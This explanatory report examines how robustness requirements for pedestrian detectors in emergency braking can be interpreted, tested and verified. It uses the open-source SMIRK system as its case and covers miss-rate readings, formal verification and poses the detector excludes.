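# Robustness requirements for pedestrian recognition: pose, size, appearance and "all situations"

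## Pedestrian emergency braking and the four robustness requirements

Pedestrian emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that automatically brakes a car in the last seconds before it would hit a pedestrian. The driver stays responsible for the car. To brake correctly, the function has to tell a person from a traffic cone or an animal. Engineers usually use a pedestrian detector for this, which is a neural network trained on labelled images to draw boxes around people.

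Developers of such a detector must show that it is acceptably safe in a stated context. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument rests on two kinds of requirements. A performance requirement sets a number, such as the highest share of pedestrians the detector may miss within 50 m. A robustness requirement names variations in the input under which the detector must still work, such as people of any size or in any clothing. Robustness requirements are short and sound obvious, but it is much less obvious how a tester would confirm one.

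*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete example. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system from RISE, a Swedish research institute, and several industrial partners, who released the code, requirements, test results and 185 GB of images. It runs only in a driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and RISE warns users in the code repository, *SMIRK*, never to run it in a real vehicle. The simulated world is a rural road on a clear day with at most one pedestrian, and the detector is a small network of about 7.5 million parameters. SMIRK's scores are therefore no guide to the state of the art, but the system is useful as an example because outsiders can check its documentation line by line.

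### From radar to brakes

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. The software calculates the time to collision from each object's speed relative to the car, assuming that both hold their course and speed. When that time is below four seconds, it passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the pedestrian is standing still, the car covers 78 m in four seconds at 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK was designed for, and 33 m at 30 km/h.

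The detector is a version of YOLOv5, a widely used network. It divides an image into a grid, predicts boxes with confidence scores for each part of the grid and discards duplicates. SMIRK treats a box as a pedestrian if its confidence score is at least 0.448. The developers chose that threshold to limit false alarms to one per thousand development images.

After a positive verdict, the software sends the image to an input monitor, a runtime check that rejects images unlike the training data. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar content badly, so a large rebuilding error marks the object as an anomaly. A final set of rules rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If enough confidence remains, SMIRK brakes, always with full power.

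These checks run in series, so the input monitor can cancel a detection but cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. Borg and colleagues had to balance two hazards. A pedestrian the system misses may die, though the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the car brakes hard for something other than a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Every check after the detector lowers the risk of ghost braking but raises the risk of a miss. The developers also designed SMIRK to treat any object the monitor has rejected as an anomaly in all later images, so one wrong rejection of a real pedestrian would stand for the rest of the encounter. The monitor does not check objects closer than 10 m, because the developers found it unreliable there.

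### SOTIF and AMLAS

One of the two published methods that shaped SMIRK's safety case is SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), the standard ISO 21448. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but does not perform well enough, such as when a detector misses someone even though the camera works and the software has no bugs. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults, and SMIRK's developers assumed they had met it. Under SOTIF, developers write requirements, analyse the risks and look for triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that cause a failure. If the risk is too high, they change the function and begin again. They then test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the remaining unknown ones are. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the standard, in which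 a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because that person moves faster than any pedestrian in the training data. The paper adds that nobody can specify every such combination for pedestrians in advance.

AMLAS is narrower and covers only the machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written piece of the safety argument, and the whole process yields 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. In the requirements stage, developers must always include both performance and robustness. Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform well on inputs "different but similar" to the training data, and they suggest finding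 robustness requirements by listing the dimensions along which inputs vary. Pose, size and appearance are such dimensions, while "all situations" covers every dimension at once. In the data stage, developers build three separate sets of images and keep the verification set out of training. AMLAS gives no general figure for how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues say that both methods give high-level guidance and that each project has to work out the details.

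### Boxes, overlap and misses

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with reference boxes that enclose the people actually present. Human labellers usually draw the reference boxes, but for SMIRK the simulator supplied them. Two boxes rarely match exactly, so testers measure their overlap as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no overlap.

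Suppose a pedestrian's reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. If the offset is 14 pixels, they share 2,600 and cover 5,400, and the IoU falls to 0.48. The customary threshold is 0.5, so only the first box counts as a detection. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which introduced a large benchmark of street images, justifies this loose threshold on the grounds that pedestrians are not rigid. A swinging arm changes the width of the box even if the person stays in place.

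A reference box without a match is a miss, or false negative. A detector's box without a match is a false positive. The miss rate, in the form that *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) gives, follows from the counts:

miss rate = misses / (correct detections + misses)

Under these rules, if the detector finds a pedestrian but draws the box badly, the box has no match and counts as a false positive, even though a person is standing there. Borg and colleagues show two such cases from SMIRK. In one, the detector's box was much smaller than the reference box (IoU 0.3), partly because what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian had stretched the reference box downwards. In the other, the detector's box was much too large (IoU 0.4). If either pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been right. A false positive in an image therefore differs from ghost braking on the road,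 and Borg and colleagues recommend that companies train their own staff in the distinction.

The same bad box normally counts as a miss too, because it leaves the reference box without a match. Borg and colleagues define a miss more narrowly, as an image with a pedestrian and no detector's box at all. But their totals suggest that they counted in the usual way. On the internal test images, the 134,948 correct detections and 191 misses add up to exactly the 135,139 pedestrians present, so there is no separate category for pedestrians who were found but badly boxed.

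Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, propose splitting false positives by cause. A scale error is a box of the wrong size that is centred on a pedestrian to within a fifth of the reference box's width and height. A localization error is a box that overlaps a pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.25 but is neither a match nor a scale error. The remaining false positives are ghost detections, which are unrelated to any person. Feifel and colleagues argue that these disrupt an automated vehicle most. For a braking function, the number of ghost detections is more useful than the total number of false positives.

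A single miss rate also hides a choice. If testers lower the confidence threshold, the detector finds more people and raises more false alarms; if they raise it, the reverse happens. Benchmarks therefore often report the log-average miss rate. Testers read off the miss rate at nine settings, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and combine the nine values m₁ to m₉:

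log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

This measure is a geometric mean, so miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10% average to 20%, compared with 23% for an ordinary average. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a study by York and the car-parts maker Bosch, reports 29.03% for its detector on real street images, counting pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. That figure combines results from strict and lax settings, so it does not mean the detector would miss 29% of people in use. SMIRK's developers thought the measure needlessly complex for images with one pedestrian and reported counts at a single threshold, so their scores can't be compared with benchmark scores.

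### The requirements

SMIRK's specification contains six performance requirements and four robustness requirements. "Ego" is the car that carries the system, and ODD stands for operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work.

| Requirement | Demand | Numerical target | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-PER-REQ1 | Identify pedestrians | accuracy of 93% | 80 m |
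| SYS-PER-REQ2 | Limit misses | miss rate of at most 7% | 50 m |
| SYS-PER-REQ3 | Limit false positives | at most 0.1% per image | 80 m |
| SYS-PER-REQ4 | Avoid repeated misses | at most 1 miss in 5 consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | 80 m |
| SYS-PER-REQ5 | Locate pedestrians | within 50 cm | 80 m |
| SYS-PER-REQ6 | Keep up with the camera | at least 10 images per second | none stated |
| SYS-ROB-REQ1 | "perform as required in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD" | none | 50 m, in camera view |
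| SYS-ROB-REQ2 | identify pedestrians "irrespective of their upright pose" | none | 50 m, in camera view |
| SYS-ROB-REQ3 | identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size" | none | 50 m, in camera view |
| SYS-ROB-REQ4 | identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance" | none | 50 m, in camera view |

The requirements on pose, size and appearance each include the phrase "with respect to the camera", so they concern how a person looks in the image.

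SMIRK's camera has a 45-degree field of view, which is about 8 m wide at a distance of 10 m. None of the four robustness requirements covers a person outside it, however close the car is. At 70 km/h, the radar can trigger the detector when the car is 78 m from a standing pedestrian. For the next 28 m, or nearly a second and a half, only the performance requirements apply.

Borg and colleagues test the 93% "accuracy" requirement by dividing correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian to detect. On their internal test images within 80 m, a detector that found every pedestrian would have scored 96.1%, and SMIRK's scored 96.0%. For repeated misses, the specification allows failure in 1% of five-image sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. On the verification images, 2.3% of sequences failed with the input monitor switched on, which meets the 3% limit but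 exceeds the 1% limit.

The robustness requirements set no numerical targets of their own. SYS-ROB-REQ1 uses the phrase "perform as required", which refers back to other requirements, so their targets can apply to it. The requirements on pose, size and appearance say only "identify" and, read literally, would be breached by a single missed pedestrian.

### Where the wording came from

SMIRK's developers adapted most of these requirements from earlier work. "All situations" comes from Gauerhof and colleagues, who considered a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in Britain by daylight. Their detector had to identify everyone on or close to the crossing from 50 m away, which they gave as the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h. At the braking rate they assume, 20 km/h per second, the car stops in three seconds and 25 m. They do not say what makes up the other 25 m. They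 allowed one miss in five images because the next component in the chain ignores changes that last a single image. Their camera took 30 images per second. SMIRK keeps the same rule at ten images per second, so each missed image lasts three times as long.

To support "all situations", Gauerhof and colleagues explain only that the requirement does not apply outside the ODD, where the car reverts to a fail-safe mode or hands control to the driver. They give no method for checking every situation inside the ODD. Their images came from five locations, mostly from one, and they concluded that they could not assess whether the detector met the requirement. They also had a robustness requirement on component failures, prompted by wear such as a scratched lens. None of SMIRK's four robustness requirements covers component failures, although SMIRK's data requirements mention failure modes.

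The pose requirement comes from AMLAS, four of whose six authors had also worked on the crossing study. Hawkins and colleagues gave it as an example, worded "irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera". Borg and colleagues added "upright" because they did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road. The 93% accuracy figure comes from the same example. AMLAS examples are only illustrations, so nobody had derived 93% from an acceptable accident rate. Borg and colleagues report that they checked the figure empirically for SMIRK, which shows that their detector could reach 93% but not that 93% is safe enough.

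Size and appearance, which the earlier requirements had not named, were added last, during a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure for finding defects in a document. Reviewers from the partner organisations, all of them active in automotive research and development, each read the specification from an assigned point of view. Two weeks later they met to compare findings, the lead authors revised the text, and the reviewers who had raised each problem checked the correction. The team also used the reviewers' independent findings to estimate how much work remained, by capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals. If two reviewers find mostly the same defects, few are probably left. The published rationale for adding size and appearance is that the reviewers identified them, and it includes no limit on how small a pedestrian may be or how unusual the clothing.

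## What "irrespective of" requires

The requirements on pose, size and appearance all depend on the phrase "irrespective of", which in ordinary English means that something makes no difference. A tester needs a more precise condition that a set of results either meets or fails. At least five such conditions fit the phrase, and the same detector can meet one and fail another.

### Five readings

Let x be one pedestrian in one image and X the set of all cases a requirement covers. For SMIRK, X contains upright pedestrians within 50 m, in camera view and inside the ODD. Let m(x) be 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it finds them. The miss rate M is the average of m(x) over X, and Mₛ is the average over one slice s, such as children. The developers choose τ, the highest miss rate they permit, which is 7% for SMIRK. Under one reading of "irrespective of", they would also have to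 choose δ, the largest difference in miss rate between slices that they tolerate.

| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Zero-miss | m(x) = 0 for every x in X |
| Average | M ≤ τ |
| Slice | Mₛ ≤ τ for every slice s |
| Gap | highest Mₛ − lowest Mₛ ≤ δ |
| Human-referenced | m(x) = 0 for every x in X that people can recognise |

The zero-miss reading is the literal one, and a detector that meets it also meets the other four. The gap reading comes closest to "makes no difference", but a bad detector can meet it by missing 40% of children and 40% of adults. The slice reading allows unequal performance. A detector that misses 1% of adults and 6% of children keeps both miss rates under 7%, yet it is six times as likely to miss a child. Developers who want both low miss rates and a small gap have to specify both.

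If the slices don't overlap and together cover every case, the overall miss rate is a weighted average of theirs:

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₙMₙ

Each weight w is the share of pedestrians who fall in that slice, so a detector that meets the slice reading also meets the average reading. Meeting the average reading doesn't guarantee meeting the slice reading, because a slice with a small weight can have a very high miss rate and barely change M. SMIRK's slices overlap (a running man can belong to three of them), so its testers have to check the average separately.

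### Pedestrians at the edge of the image

The readings can give very different results on SMIRK's verification images. Without the input monitor, the detector missed 165 pedestrians within 50 m. Borg and colleagues divide this by all 92,592 images in that range and report a miss rate of 0.18%. Only 87,012 of those images contain a pedestrian, so the correct rate is 0.19%. Both figures are well within the limit if the requirement applies to the average miss rate.

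One slice contains the pedestrians whose reference box touches the edge of the image, mostly people entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector missed 165 of these 1,031 people, or 16%. That is more than twice the permitted rate, so the detector fails the requirement under the slice reading. It also fails under the gap reading for any δ below about 16 percentage points.

The 165 misses among close pedestrians and the 165 among pedestrians touching the edge of the picture are probably the same misses. The published totals are not broken down by image, so they cannot confirm this, but both groups also have 22 false positives. Pedestrians at the edge are also likely to be close, because at 50 m a person would have to stand about 21 m to one side to touch the left or right edge, and SMIRK's scripts start crossing pedestrians just 5 m from the road. The internal test images show nearly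 the same pattern, with 172 misses at close range and 169 at the edge, where the miss rate was 22%. If the misses are the same, the detector found every one of the roughly 86,000 close pedestrians in the verification images who did not touch the edge.

The 1,031 people at the edge make up only 1.2% of the close pedestrians. If the detector had missed all of them and nobody else, its overall miss rate would have been 1.2%, so the results for this group alone could not have made it fail the requirement if it is read as an average.

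How much these misses matter for braking depends on how the car is moving. SMIRK's developers recorded the images from a stationary car. A person who walks into a parked car's view touches the edge of the picture briefly, and the camera takes another picture a tenth of a second later. But when a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course at constant speeds, the pedestrian stays in the same direction from the car. With SMIRK's 45-degree camera, someone running across the road at 3 m/s in front of a car doing 26 km/h would stay at the edge of the picture until the impact. The detector could then miss the same person repeatedly, and the car might not brake at all.

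The requirement's wording does not make clear whether a person who is partly outside the picture is "captured in the field of view", so a developer could object that the requirement does not cover that person. Being at the edge of the image has little to do with pose, size or appearance, so this slice is most relevant to the "all situations" requirement. Borg and colleagues classify these pedestrians as occluded, describe the weaker result as expected and record it in their log of erroneous behaviour. They conclude that the detector meets all the requirements.

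They use more than one reading. On the internal test images, they argue that the detector is robust because its accuracy is consistent across all slices except the one at the edge, which is the gap reading without a value for δ. For children, whom they call the "most troublesome slice", they apply the numerical targets separately, which is the slice reading. With the input monitor on, the miss rate for children within 50 m was 0.81%, well inside the target. They do not report the same check for the edge slice, which would have failed it.

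### What people can see

Nobody expects a camera to find a pedestrian in a completely black picture. The human-referenced reading sets the limit at human ability, so the detector must succeed wherever people can. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) describes how to test such a requirement for image changes like blur, frost and noise.

They first needed a scale for how much a change damages a picture. They built it on visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of how much of the original picture's information survives, where 1 means perfect quality:

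visual change = 1 − VIF

The researchers set the value to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They showed pictures to about 2,000 people online, for 200 milliseconds each, and asked whether there was a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture. The limit for each kind of change is the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. It was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for random colour shifts.

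Within those limits, a model has to meet two requirements. Correctness-preservation means its accuracy on altered pictures is at least as high as on the originals. Prediction-preservation means its answers, right or wrong, stay the same as often as they do under the smallest changes. Testers can check prediction-preservation without labelling the pictures.

Both requirements are weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because they concern averages rather than every picture a person can recognise. They are also relative to the network's results on the original pictures. In one worked example, a network satisfies correctness-preservation by correctly classifying a third of the original pictures and a third of the brightness-altered ones. A safety case would also need an absolute target.

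None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. That sounds damning, but the test is very strict. A model passes correctness-preservation only if

estimated drop in accuracy + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

A model that does equally well on both sets of pictures therefore fails, unless the standard deviation is zero. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, scored 99.5% on clean pictures and 99.1% on noisy ones. With a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points, it needed to score a full point higher on the noisy pictures than on the clean ones, which would have required an accuracy above 100%. Other failures are more convincing. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the researchers changed the contrast within the range that people tolerate.

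The main difficulty for pedestrian detection is that this scale measures damage to a picture. Pose, body size and clothing can vary without any such damage, so the scale sets no limit for them. Researchers could ask people whether they see a pedestrian in pictures that vary in these ways, but Hu and colleagues tested only cars and left detection to future work. There is also an objection in principle to tying the requirement to human sight. People overlook pedestrians in dark clothes at night, so such a requirement would excuse the detector in the cases where drivers most need help.

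### Can tests verify the literal requirement?

Many safety engineers doubt that any amount of testing could show that a detector meets the zero-miss reading. Their argument has four premises:

1. The requirement covers every pedestrian the car may meet in the ODD.
2. "Pedestrian" has no complete definition to test against.
3. Testers can only ever use a finite number of images.
4. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one image may still miss one in a similar image.

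If all four are true, a detector could pass every test and still violate the requirement. Tests can still show that a detector violates it, as SMIRK's 165 close-range misses do.

The first premise only restates the literal reading. Developers who adopt the average or slice reading drop that premise, but they still have to work out statistically how many independent tests they need.

Hu and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for vision "in the first place" because they cannot specify clear requirements for recognising things. A complete definition of a pedestrian, if one existed, might therefore have made the neural network unnecessary. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what society expects of a system and what its written requirements capture.

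In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues translate "identify pedestrians" into a requirement that a box be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that encloses the whole person. Testers can measure this, and it is much stricter than the usual overlap threshold, since a box 10% too wide and 10% too tall still has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.83. But the requirement does not specify who counts as a pedestrian.

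Human labellers partly solve the problem, because they can decide whether someone on a skateboard in a picture counts as a pedestrian without needing a definition. Testers can use these judgements to score the pictures they already have, but not to work out which pictures are missing.

In SMIRK's simulator, a tester can cover every pedestrian in the ODD, because Borg and colleagues define them by listing eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual, business casual or business clothes, one child and one male construction worker. They scripted 616 scenarios for each figure, or 4,928 in total. The resulting claim applies only to these eight figures, not to people on real roads.

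The argument still holds there because it doesn't depend on the premise about definitions. The eight figures can walk or run at any speed below 15 km/h and cross at any angle, but the scripts for crossing pedestrians use only four speeds and seven angles. The number of possible pictures is finite, but too large to test them all. SMIRK's camera produces 752 × 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, so there are 256 to the power of 1,082,880 different pictures, a number with about 2.6 million digits.

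Much therefore depends on the last premise. If a detector's confidence could change only slowly from one picture to the next, a finite number of tests might be enough. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much an output changes per unit of change in the input. Suppose the detector's confidence in a tested picture exceeds the threshold by g. Then it stays above the threshold in every picture whose distance from the tested one is less than

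g / L

With enough tests, these safe neighbourhoods would overlap and cover everything in between. For an ordinary network, though, the smallest provable L is usually large, so each neighbourhood is tiny. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a detector with built-in Lipschitz constraints, intended to make it robust against adversarial changes, which are small alterations chosen to fool it. SMIRK's detector has no such constraint. If its close-range misses were all at the edge, its close-range miss rate was 16% for people whose boxes touched the edge and zero for everyone else.

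### Proof instead of tests

Tests can cover only a finite number of pictures, but formal verification can prove a claim about every picture in a set. The user specifies the network, the set of allowed inputs, and a condition the output must meet. A typical set contains every picture that differs from a chosen photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. The verifier calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the network's confidence is above the detection threshold, no picture in the set can cause a miss. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier can split the problem into smaller parts and try again. It ends with a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

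*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a tool of this kind, won the field's annual contest. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Even so, many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so a counterexample very close to the threshold may be valid on one machine and not on another.

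*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an object-detection benchmark based on YOLOv2, an older relative of SMIRK's detector. A verifier has to prove that, for every permitted change to a picture, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This applies the zero-miss reading to small changes to one picture. But the benchmark's developers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one, and the pictures are 52 × 52 pixels, while SMIRK's have about 133 times as many pixels. The stated property also sets no minimum overlap between the box and the object.

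*VerifIoU* (2024) addresses overlap in two steps. A standard verifier first finds limits on how far each side of the box can move. The method then calculates the IoU values possible within those limits. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If the verifier proves that no side of the detector's box can be more than 5 pixels out of place, the worst case is a box of 30 × 90 pixels, with an IoU of 2,700 / 4,000 = 0.675. That is above 0.5, so the person counts as detected in every picture in the set. The researchers tested the method on tasks including runway detection for aircraft.

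Detectors of a practical size remain difficult to verify. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, described verifying networks such as YOLOX as infeasible in most cases with limited resources. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), even the most prestigious verification contests included only simple segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, with fewer than a million parameters. SMIRK's detector, though small, has more than seven million.

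Verifiers are also limited in the kinds of change they can handle. Noise in each pixel is easy to describe mathematically, but it has little to do with pose or clothing. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) gets closer by verifying networks that locate key points in airport pictures, under changes in brightness and contrast and when people or vehicles appear near an aircraft. For the people and vehicles, it uses a convex hull, which contains every weighted blend of a given set of pictures. If one picture shows a person on the left and another shows the same person on the right, the blends contain two faint figures rather than the person standing in the middle.

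*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers camera movement. A homography is the distortion of a picture when a camera turns or moves past a flat surface. It could describe how a road marking looks from a slightly different position. For a pedestrian in front of a field, it is exact only if the camera turns on the spot, because the person shifts against the background when the camera moves sideways.

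None of these methods covers a set like "every running pedestrian within 50 m". Proving something about that set would require a mathematical definition of it, which is still missing and which the argument about testing did not need. Another neural network could generate the pedestrians, and the generator and detector could be verified together. The contest's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows properties that involve more than one network, so a user could at least write such a property down. The proof would then hold only for the pedestrians the generator can produce, much as SMIRK's list holds only for eight figures.

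## Upright pose and the poses it leaves out

Pose is how a person's body is arranged and turned in the camera's view, and it has three parts. Joint configuration is the angles at the knees, hips, elbows and other joints. Orientation is the direction the body faces relative to the camera, such as front, side or back. Posture is the body's overall position relative to the ground: standing, bending, crouching, kneeling, sitting or lying.

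Each part can change while the others stay the same. Someone lying straight on the ground can have the same joint angles as someone standing to attention. A runner's joint angles don't depend on the camera's position, but the stride is barely visible from the front because the legs swing towards and away from the lens.

SMIRK's phrase "upright pose with respect to the camera" combines three ideas. "Upright" describes posture, which depends on the ground and not on the camera. "With respect to the camera" suggests orientation, and "pose" on its own often means joint configuration. The requirement could mean only that the camera may view a standing person from any side, or also that the person's arms and legs may be in any position. Borg and colleagues' data requirements suggest the wider meaning. One calls for pedestrians at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, to cover different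 poses, and another calls for every angle from which the camera can see an upright pedestrian, though neither mentions arms.

### Where upright ends

SMIRK excludes people sitting or lying on the road, but several ordinary postures fall between those two and standing.

| Person | Posture | Upright? | Named in SMIRK's exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tying a shoe | bending, or kneeling on one knee | doubtful | no |
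| A wheelchair user | sitting, with the torso vertical | torso only | unclear |
| A child picking up a ball | crouching | no | no |
| Someone who has fallen | lying, or sitting up afterwards | no | yes |

The pose requirement probably doesn't cover the person tying a shoe or the crouching child, because neither is upright, but someone who read only the exclusion would assume that SMIRK can handle them. The child's movement may also put them outside SMIRK's ODD, which allows only pedestrians who stand still or move at a constant speed in a constant direction. A child who runs into the road and stops at the ball breaks that condition by slowing down, but a child who is already crouching when the car arrives meets it.

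A wheelchair user counts as "sitting on the road" only if the phrase means sitting anywhere in the carriageway, rather than on the asphalt itself. *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people using mobility aids, points out that public datasets use broad categories such as "pedestrian". Test data therefore often can't settle such cases.

Only the explanation of the pose requirement excludes a fallen person. The published summary of the ODD permits a stationary pedestrian, and neither it nor the requirement to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m limits posture. Under a literal reading, someone lying in the road therefore still counts towards that miss rate. Developers who want to exclude a posture have to state the exclusion in the ODD or in every requirement it affects.

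### Can developers exclude people who are on the road anyway?

There is a good argument for the exclusion. SMIRK's images contain only people who walk or run, so its developers have no evidence about how well it detects people on the ground, and it is better to claim only what the evidence supports. The driver also remains responsible for the car. Extending the detector to people on the ground could increase ghost braking, because a person lying down can resemble a bag, a blanket or debris.

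But posture is harder to monitor than most limits of an ODD. A car can measure its own speed, and a driver can see that it is snowing, so either can tell when the function has left the conditions it was designed for. A car that can't recognise someone lying ahead can't tell that it has left those conditions, so it can't warn the driver or switch to a fail-safe mode. Even if SMIRK's radar picks up a person on the ground, the car won't brake unless the detector happens to recognise them.

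In Japan, people lying on the road made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties between 2012 and 2016 but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths, according to nationwide data cited in NUP-REPORT, a reporting proposal described below. A casualty who had been lying on the road was about 14 times as likely to have died as the average pedestrian casualty. In a later analysis of 2,452 such collisions, more than 80% happened at night, which SMIRK's daylight-only ODD excludes regardless of pose.

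Excluding some poses is therefore a reasonable way to state what the detector can do, but it doesn't remove the hazard. Under SOTIF, a person on the ground can be a triggering condition. The developers would still have to estimate how often the car will encounter such a person, and then either accept the risk openly or reduce it by other means.

### How SMIRK tested pose

SMIRK's testers classed pedestrians moving at 3 m/s or more as "running" and slower ones as "walking". The scripts used speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s. Borg and colleagues report recall, the share of pedestrians found, which is 100% minus the miss rate.

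| Verification images, all distances | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| With the input monitor | 96.7% | 96.5% |

These figures include pedestrians at every distance, but the requirement applies only up to 50 m. About 95% of the detector's misses (4,045 of 4,255) were people more than 80 m away.

The published counts allow an estimate for the distances that matter. The input monitor cancelled 2,762 correct detections, 1,166 of runners and 1,596 of walkers, all within 50 m. Runners make up 28% of all pedestrians because the camera takes ten images per second, so it records slow people more often. The same effect applies at any distance, so the 87,012 pedestrians within 50 m should include roughly 24,400 runners and 62,600 walkers.

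The detector itself missed another 165 people at close range, and the published results don't include how many of them were running. Depending on how those 165 divide between runners and walkers, SMIRK with its monitor on missed between 4.8% and 5.5% of runners within 50 m, and between 2.5% and 2.8% of walkers. Both rates are within the 7% limit, but SMIRK missed runners about twice as often as walkers, a difference that can't be seen in the pooled recalls. Almost all of the difference comes from the monitor, since the detector alone missed at most 0.7% of nearby runners.

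Even a correct comparison of speeds would show little about pose, because the detector receives one image at a time and a single image does not record speed. People's legs move apart and together as they walk or run, so the walking and running slices each contain both positions. Each slice also mixes people seen from the front, the side and the back.

Standing pedestrians are missing from the images, although the data requirements ask for them. All 202,712 pedestrians in the verification set are walking or running. People who stand still appear only in the system tests, where the whole simulated car drives towards a pedestrian. At least three of those 25 scenarios used a stationary person. SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23.

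The testers examined orientation less closely than speed. For each figure, 560 of the 616 scripted scenarios show someone crossing the road, at seven angles from 30 to 150 degrees. In 28 the person walks or runs towards the car, and in another 28 away from it. The testers did not score these directions separately, although the scripts recorded them and no new images would have been needed. Borg and colleagues offer a map of where the boxes lie in the image as evidence that the data cover different camera angles. The map shows whether people were on the left or the right of the picture, but not which side of their body faced the camera.

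### What pose does to real detectors

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* measured these effects on real streets by running eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. Five of the detectors were specialised for pedestrians and three were versions of YOLOv12, a newer relative of SMIRK's network. The data included 17 marked body points for each person, such as knees and wrists, and the researchers used these to calculate pose automatically.

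Legs counted as "aligned" if neither knee bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together or roughly parallel. An elbow counted as bent at 90 degrees or more. A person was in side view if the body was turned 60 to 120 degrees from facing the camera, in either direction.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with aligned legs than for others. Since 38.9% of the pedestrians had aligned legs, this gap implies average miss rates of about 26.6% for them and 19.8% for everyone else. The miss rate was also 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for those seen from the front and 6.3 points higher than for those seen from behind.

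People with aligned legs are usually standing still, which is the case SMIRK's image tests left out. People crossing the road are typically seen from the side. Every gap kept the same direction when the researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, so small, distant figures don't explain the result.

The gaps depend heavily on the detector. At a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.1% of all pedestrians, with a gap of 2.1 points between those with aligned legs and those with other leg positions. The larger YOLOv12 model missed 27.5%, with a gap of 14.8 points. Training a smaller YOLOv12 on pedestrian images cut its gap at that threshold from 13.8 points to under 7. In general, the detectors that missed fewer people also had smaller gaps between poses.

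The study can't show that leg position itself causes the misses. People waiting at a kerb may stand behind parked cars more often than people who are walking, and the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden. The researchers checked for size, but they did not compare stances among people who were equally hidden. Their labels also mix how the joints are bent with which way the person is facing, because a knee that bends towards the camera can look straight in a flat picture. A simulator could separate the two by turning the same figure on the spot. The study doesn't score sitting, crouching or lying.

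### A proposal for reporting other postures

NUP-REPORT 1.0, a preprint from July 2026, proposes a common way to report results for non-upright pedestrians. Its single author developed it from published literature, without a formal expert panel or trials in several laboratories. It is not a standard and sets no pass mark. The author is a named inventor on a patent application for detecting fallen people.

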